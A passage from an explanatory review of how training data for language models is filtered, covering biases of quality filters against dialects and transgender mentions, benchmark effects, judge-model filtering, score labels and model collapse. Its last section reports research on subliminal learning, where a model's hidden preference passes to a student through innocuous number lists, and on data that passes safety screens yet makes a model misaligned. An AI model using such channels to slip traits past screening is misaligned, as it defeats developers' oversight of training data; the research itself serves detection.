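Native English speakers don't all write in the style of Wikipedia or a textbook. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from US high-school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher, though the effect of each factor was modest. The filter's scores were unrelated to the factual reliability of news sources and only weakly related to the grades of student essays.

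GPT-3's filter is old, but later researchers have found similar problems. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined ten quality and language filters using what website creators wrote about themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as evidence that quality filters often exclude communities and topics.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic detector to look for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans use. They found it in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, about one thirtieth as often. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English.

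However, the detector was often wrong. Native speakers checked texts it had found in another corpus, C4. They saw features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the detector gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names. The comparison of 16 filters used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the difference may come from filters correctly removing spam. In a separate test, most filters rated transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and song lyrics. But this test had no transcripts of white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally.

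In the perplexity table, training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised perplexity by a factor of 2.3 on tweets in African American-aligned English and 2.0 on tweets in white-aligned English. Most of the increase is therefore common to both groups, though it is somewhat larger for tweets in African American-aligned English.

A corpus may also go through filters for harmful content, which have biases too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A blocklist of sexual terms flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged fewer of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7%). Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged content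 in a sample of 500 sentences, but the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. These results concern who a text mentions rather than who wrote it, and they do not show that quality classifiers have the same bias.

### What better benchmark results show

The main argument for these filters is that models trained on the filtered data perform better. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and one on its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. FineWeb-Edu also matched the final MMLU score of Matrix, another web dataset, with almost ten times fewer tokens.

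These are large gains, but the prompt's criterion is usefulness in school, and the benchmarks consist largely of school and exam questions. The researchers also chose the cutoff of 3 by comparing benchmark results, seeking the best balance between tests of knowledge and others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks how an everyday scene continues.

Nait Saada and colleagues likewise attribute the gains from two-set classifiers to a better match with the benchmarks. The best results on ARC-Easy came from using ARC-Easy itself as the chosen set. *Blu-WERP* (2025) compared four classifiers, and one built to find text similar to benchmarks had the highest average accuracy, 53.8%. A classifier that imitated Llama 3.3 70B's scores reached 51.3%.

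The gains can be useful even if the training data matches the benchmarks, since many users want a model that knows science. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu also predicted research papers and computer code better, so it learned more than how to answer exam questions.

But benchmarks of this kind can't measure most of the harm filtering does. Deas and colleagues point out that they are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a model could get much worse at understanding it without its score falling. Similarly, the FineWeb-Edu model got worse at predicting sports reports and casual conversation while its benchmark scores rose. The discarded text can also be useful for training, since a model trained on rejected documents in *From Data to Device* still improved.

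A developer can look for these losses by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing their perplexity on text from each group and subject that matters. People need to check the text samples first, because the text that an automatic detector labels as a dialect may mostly be lists of rappers.

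## Whether models trained on filtered data are better

Because a filter removes sound and difficult examples along with errors, a model trained on what remains can turn out better or worse.

The best-known early success is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which filtered Alpaca, a dataset used to teach Meta's LLaMA models to follow instructions. Alpaca contained 52,002 instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The researchers had ChatGPT score the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, a rejection rate of 82%, and used them to train LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

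On four sets of test instructions, GPT-4 preferred the filtered models' answers to those of models trained on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 may have shared ChatGPT's biases, but three people also compared the two 13B models on 160 instructions. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 times, lost 33 and tied 64, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce.

Benchmarks with fixed answers show a smaller benefit. Each cell gives the accuracy of the 7B model, then the 13B model.

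| Benchmark | 9,229 random examples | 9,229 best-scored examples | All 52,002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 31.9, 38.6 | 33.8, 38.9 | 33.0, 38.7 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.9, 33.4 | 26.0, 34.4 | 25.9, 33.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.6, 15.2 | 12.2, 15.9 | 11.7, 15.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.9, 45.0 | 38.8, 46.1 | 40.9, 47.9 |

Models trained on the highest-scored examples beat models trained on randomly chosen ones in every comparison, though on HumanEval the difference was one problem out of 164. On MMLU, the model trained on the full dataset scored highest, by about two points. The filter also rejected 88% of the programming examples, leaving 85, and Chen and colleagues attribute the filtered model's weak coding to this.

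Much of the benefit of filtering probably depended on the original answers being poor. When the researchers filtered a version of Alpaca whose answers GPT-4 had written, training on the best quarter gave results comparable to training on the full set.

### Which comparison isolates the filter

A filter changes both the quality and the amount of the data, so its apparent benefit depends on the comparison:

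- Comparing with a random selection of equal size shows whether the judge picks better examples than chance would.
- Comparing with all the data shows whether a developer who already has the annotations should discard any.
- Comparing at equal compute means repeating the filtered examples until both models have had the same amount of training. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this after keeping the best-scored half of its data.

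In the first two comparisons, which Chen and colleagues made, each model went through its own data the same number of times, so the model trained on all of Alpaca received 5.6 times as many training steps. This makes the filtered model's success with human reviewers more impressive, and part of its deficit on MMLU could come from shorter training rather than from missing examples.

Whether filtering appears to help can depend on what the filtered data is compared with. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) ranked synthetic texts by an audit score and trained a small model on each quarter of the ranking (1,373 texts) to detect which aspects of education a text discussed. The model's F1 score rose from 0.285 with the lowest-scored quarter to 0.411 with the highest. But a model trained on the whole corpus had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.418,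 than the one trained on the highest-scored quarter, and its error in estimating sentiment was also lower (0.40 against 0.53).

### Answer filtering in OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts project ran the most detailed test of whether removing wrong answers helps. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 worked solutions in each of three subjects. They applied about ten filters, kept 31,600 solutions per filter, and trained Qwen2.5 7B on each selection. They also trained it on 31,600 randomly chosen solutions and on all 63,200.

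One filter used a judge model to classify each solution as correct or incorrect, given the question but no reference answer. Another used a model to identify which solutions to a question agreed with the most common answer. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

| Solutions used for training | Math data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
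| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random 31,600 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Accepted by the judge | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| In agreement with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Best of the other filters | 41.1 | 42.3 | 37.5 |

Selection by the judge gave worse results than random selection in math and science, and slightly better results in code. On the math benchmarks, the model trained on math solutions the judge accepted scored 61.4, compared with 64.8 for random selection and 65.6 for keeping everything. The standard errors of the averages are about half a point, but they only measure variation across repeated tests of the same model. Training again on the same data could change the scores further, so the smaller differences are weak evidence of a real effect.

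No filter clearly beat keeping everything, and Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline. However, keeping everything had an advantage in that comparison because it allowed twice as many examples and more training. The comparison with random selection avoids this problem, and the judge still didn't help in two of three subjects.

The judge for code and science was GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model than the annotator. It may have rejected many correct solutions to hard questions, which were probably the most useful. So the experiment is good evidence against using a weak judge to filter a strong annotator's work, but much weaker evidence against using judges in general.

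In an appendix, the researchers returned to an earlier dataset of theirs, which they had filtered using known answers, unit tests and a judge model. They trained models on versions with and without this filtering:

| Model size | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

Filtering thus seems to have hurt the small model and helped the large one. Nobody knows why, and with only one pair of models at each size, the reversal could partly be luck. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a filter for a large model from experiments with a small one.

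Filtering with unit tests did no better. GPT-4o-mini wrote tests for Python solutions, and Guha and colleagues trained one model on 16,000 examples filtered with these tests and another on 16,000 unfiltered examples. The model trained on unfiltered examples scored higher on all three programming benchmarks, for example 38.5 against 36.0 on LiveCodeBench. Some of GPT-4o-mini's tests may have rejected correct code.

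Math training data filtered by a judge model produced a higher-scoring model than data filtered by a rule-based program. Both filters compared answers with known ones. The judge kept 114,000 examples and the program kept 83,000. Under the same scoring method, the model trained on the judge's selection scored 89.0 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the other model scored 82.2. Rule-based programs often reject correct answers in unusual notation, so the judge may have made fewer false rejections. The extra 31,000 examples could also explain the difference.

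Model scores were more useful for choosing questions. Keeping the programming questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult, instead of a random selection, raised the average from 39.7 to 43.0. For math, keeping the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest answers raised it from 35.2 to 41.9. These filters favor difficult questions, which a correctness filter tends to remove, as it did for the Llama 3 developers.

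### Filtering what has already passed

Adding another filter after a judge model may not help, even when the judge does. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to reason about images in *OpenMMReasoner*. A larger model wrote several solutions per question, and the researchers kept those that passed both a rule-based check and a judge model. They then tried removing very short solutions, or selecting questions by how often the larger model had solved them.

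Without further filtering, the average score on three benchmarks was 55.2. It fell to 54.2 with the length filter and 51.3 with the difficulty filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity among the solutions. Increasing the number of accepted solutions per question from one to eight had raised the average from 50.5 to 55.2, which fits that explanation. However, filtering solutions and adding them also change the amount of data, and the experiments don't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of quantity. They also don't test the judge itself, because it had already accepted the solutions in every version of the data.

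A filter can seriously harm a model if it removes most examples of one skill. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator whose developers tried adding a filter that used simple cutoffs on image properties rather than a judge's verdicts. Overall quality fell somewhat, but the score for drawing legible text dropped much more, from 0.52 to 0.12, possibly because the filter removed many of the images that contained text. The developers abandoned the filter.

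### Where filtering still helps

Filtering works better when a developer has more data than it can use in training. *From Data to Device* trained six 2.7-billion-parameter German models on 20 billion tokens each, using data of different quality. Selecting pages that a classifier had rated as more educational raised the average score on German benchmarks. The model trained on text that earlier filters had rejected performed worst.

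This 2026 result supports filtering when compute is equal. It is weaker evidence for filtering in a pipeline with only 30,000 annotations, where every rejection reduces the training data. Part of the gain may also come from the resemblance that Nait Saada and colleagues described between educational pages and benchmark questions.

### When wrong annotations do harm

The effect of an error on training depends on whether other examples contradict it. Suppose a model learns from yes/no labels, and a share e of them is flipped at random. The wrong labels cancel some of the correct ones, which weakens the pattern in the data by a factor of 1 − 2e without changing its direction. If the pattern is faint to begin with, the value of a batch is roughly:

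equivalent number of correct labels = number of labels × (1 − 2e)²

The next table applies this to judges from earlier sections, with 1,000 labels before filtering. It assumes that errors and false rejections are random.

| Judge | Error rate before and after | Labels kept | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 80%, falsely rejects 10% | 20% → 5.3% | 760 | 360 | 608 |
| Typical judge of programming comments | 7.5% → 6.0% | 944 | 723 | 733 |
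| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same comments | 7.5% → 4.3% | 810 | 723 | 677 |

The first filter raises the value of the data by more than two thirds. Filtering by Gemini's verdicts would remove over half of the errors but lower the data's value, because it would also remove so many correct labels. When errors are random and rare, a filter needs a low false-rejection rate to be worth using.

Consistent errors are much more harmful than random ones. If an annotator labels every sarcastic review as positive, no other examples contradict the mistake, and a model trained on a million such labels learns it more reliably than one trained on a thousand. If the judge makes the same mistake, filtering removes mainly the random errors and leaves the consistent ones. Errors about rare facts are also hard to outweigh. If a person's birthplace appears only once in the training data and is wrong, there are no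 correct examples to offset the error.

A worked solution with a wrong final answer can still contain thousands of words of sound reasoning. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the annotator reconsidered its own work, the trained model's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. This also shortened the solutions from about 11,600 tokens to 330, so the drop may come from length as much as from the missing self-correction. Still, it suggests that a model learns much from a solution besides its answer, which could explain why removing wrong answers helped so little.

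### Keeping everything and attaching the score

A developer can keep all the data and put the judge's score in front of each text. The model then learns what both good and bad text look like, and users ask it for good text.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on small models with 124 million parameters. A classifier rated each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the rating. When they started each text with the "good" marker after training, the model's output had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers.

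They also tried filtering, dropping whole documents with poor average ratings and repeating the rest to keep the amount of training equal. Across three tasks (avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code), markers gave the most consistent balance between avoiding unwanted text and preserving general ability. Filtering avoided more violations only in the coding task.

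However, the markers labeled single sentences or lines, while the filter removed whole documents, so part of the markers' advantage may come from finer ratings. Korbak and colleagues also used the same tools to rate the training data and to measure the results. If the toxicity classifier missed some kind of insult, neither the markers nor the final score would reflect it.

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge and trained much larger models. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated each document on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then gave an overall score and a critique of one or two sentences. The researchers put either the critique or a label from "low" to "high" in front of the document.

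In one experiment, a model with 7.5 billion parameters was trained from scratch with only the mathematics and code documents labeled. Average accuracy rose from 43.1 to 48.7. School mathematics gained the most, rising from 35.8 to 50.2, while MMLU rose only from 40.4 to 42.7. In another experiment, an existing model given further training was no better than an ordinary one unless the prompt used a label or critique to ask for good text.

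Judging the data also takes relatively little compute. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes two. The judge uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so rating a token takes about 6 billion operations, compared with 45 billion for training on it once. Writing critiques takes additional compute, but developers need to judge the data only once, even if they train on it many times.

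Gains were smaller in the final stage of training, which used instructions and answers. The average score rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. The smallest gain was on the OpenThinker data, which developers had already filtered heavily, and programming scores fell by 0.9 points on that dataset. These comparisons are between labeled and unlabeled data, so they show that the judge's ratings contain useful information, but not that labeling works better than filtering with the same ratings.

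### Repeated rounds of filtering

Some developers train a model on its own filtered output, then use the new model to write the next batch. Without a filter, models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how filtering with a judge affects this collapse.

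They used linear regression, where the model only has to estimate how strongly an outcome depends on some inputs. With one input x and one outcome y, it estimates the slope of a line through noisy data points. The judge has its own estimate of the slope, c, and accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the judge's line:

|y − c·x| ≤ r·|x| + s

A smaller r means the judge rejects more points, and s allows for noise. The judge's bias is the distance between c and the true slope. The model's only information is which points the judge accepted.

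For example, suppose the true slope is 2.0 and the judge's estimate is 2.3. The model starts with an estimate of 1.5 from a small set of real data. It generates many points at x = 1, with outcomes scattered around 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With r = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the judge accepts outcomes between 1.0 and 3.6. This removes many of the low outcomes and few of the high ones, so the average of the accepted points is 1.96. The next round starts from there:

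| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the true slope |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 0.27 |
| Limit | 2.30 | 0.30 |

The first round nearly removes the error, but every later round makes the model worse. A developer who stopped after one round would consider the filter a great success. In this example, the model still ends up better than it started, but with a more biased judge it could end up worse.

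The first round was nearly perfect partly by luck, because the starting estimate and the judge's estimate lay on opposite sides of the truth. The more general benefit is lower variance. If the real data had happened to give a starting estimate of 1.6, the first round would have led to 2.00. The round shrinks a gap of 0.10 between two starting estimates to 0.04, so chance errors in the small real dataset matter less. Yi and colleagues prove that one round improves the model on average if this reduction in variance outweighs the judge's bias and the model generates enough data.

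For repeated rounds, they prove that the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and the judge's has an upper limit of this form:

ρ²ᵏ × starting squared distance + sampling noise

Here k is the number of rounds and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks toward zero as k grows. If the number of accepted points also keeps growing, the noise disappears too, and the model converges to the judge's estimate. A more selective judge makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

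For the same reason, a model gains little from judging itself in such a setting. If the judge's estimate equals the model's, the judge rejects high and low outcomes equally often, so the average outcome stays the same. Real language models may still gain something, because recognizing a good answer can be easier than writing one.

The researchers then tried the procedure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on 500 real images. A second network, trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, selected the most realistic 10% of generated images for each digit, and the generator was then trained on those images. After 40 rounds, its FID score, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), was 21.2. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. Without the filter, the images deteriorated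 badly.

That is an impressive result for a generator trained on only 500 real images, but the judge was trained on all 60,000, and its filtering passed some of that information to the generator, as the theory predicts. A developer with 60,000 real images would do better to train on them directly. When the judge was trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse.

In a second experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters summarized news articles from the XSUM dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones and trained it on those. The model improved in the early rounds and then leveled off, while a model trained on unfiltered summaries didn't improve. The filter relied on human-written summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering with a judge model would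 work.

The linear model leaves out much of what matters for language models. It assumes that a single correct set of parameters exists and that the judge's range of plausible values contains it, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model. Because it measures quality as distance from that one point, it cannot represent a model whose answers are individually good but increasingly alike. In the process they analyze, each new model also trains only on accepted output from the previous one, whereas developers can keep adding real data, which would pull the model back toward the truth. The exact rate of convergence therefore won't apply to language models, but the warning about early gains probably will. Developers can guard against this by testing each round on human-checked data that the judge did not help select.

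### Traits that no single annotation shows

A judge that reads one annotation at a time can miss properties that exist only across thousands of them, as Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. A second model trained on the remaining answers sometimes developed a preference for the same animal.

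The student acquired the teacher's preference only when the two models shared a base model, meaning the same starting parameters. The preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, and training a student with the same starting parameters to imitate those numbers can shift its parameters in a way that also produces the preference. None of the number lists is wrong, so even a perfect judge of individual annotations would have nothing to reject.

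Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and found the effect much more fragile than it first seemed. They trained students on 10,000 number lists, mostly using LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. The rank of this addition determines how much it can change the model.

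Before training, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when all the parameters were trained, and largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. With no such instructions during testing, the share never exceeded 13%.

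These results make accidental transmission less likely in a pipeline that trains all parameters, but they don't rule it out elsewhere. Under one set of instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves reached 98%. Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI has not published. Nief and colleagues found no effect with Llama 3.1.

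The simplest precaution is to use an annotator with a different base model from the student. Developers who train a model on the output of an earlier version often can't do this, so they need to test the trained model directly for unwanted traits. Such tests also matter for data more meaningful than number lists. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.
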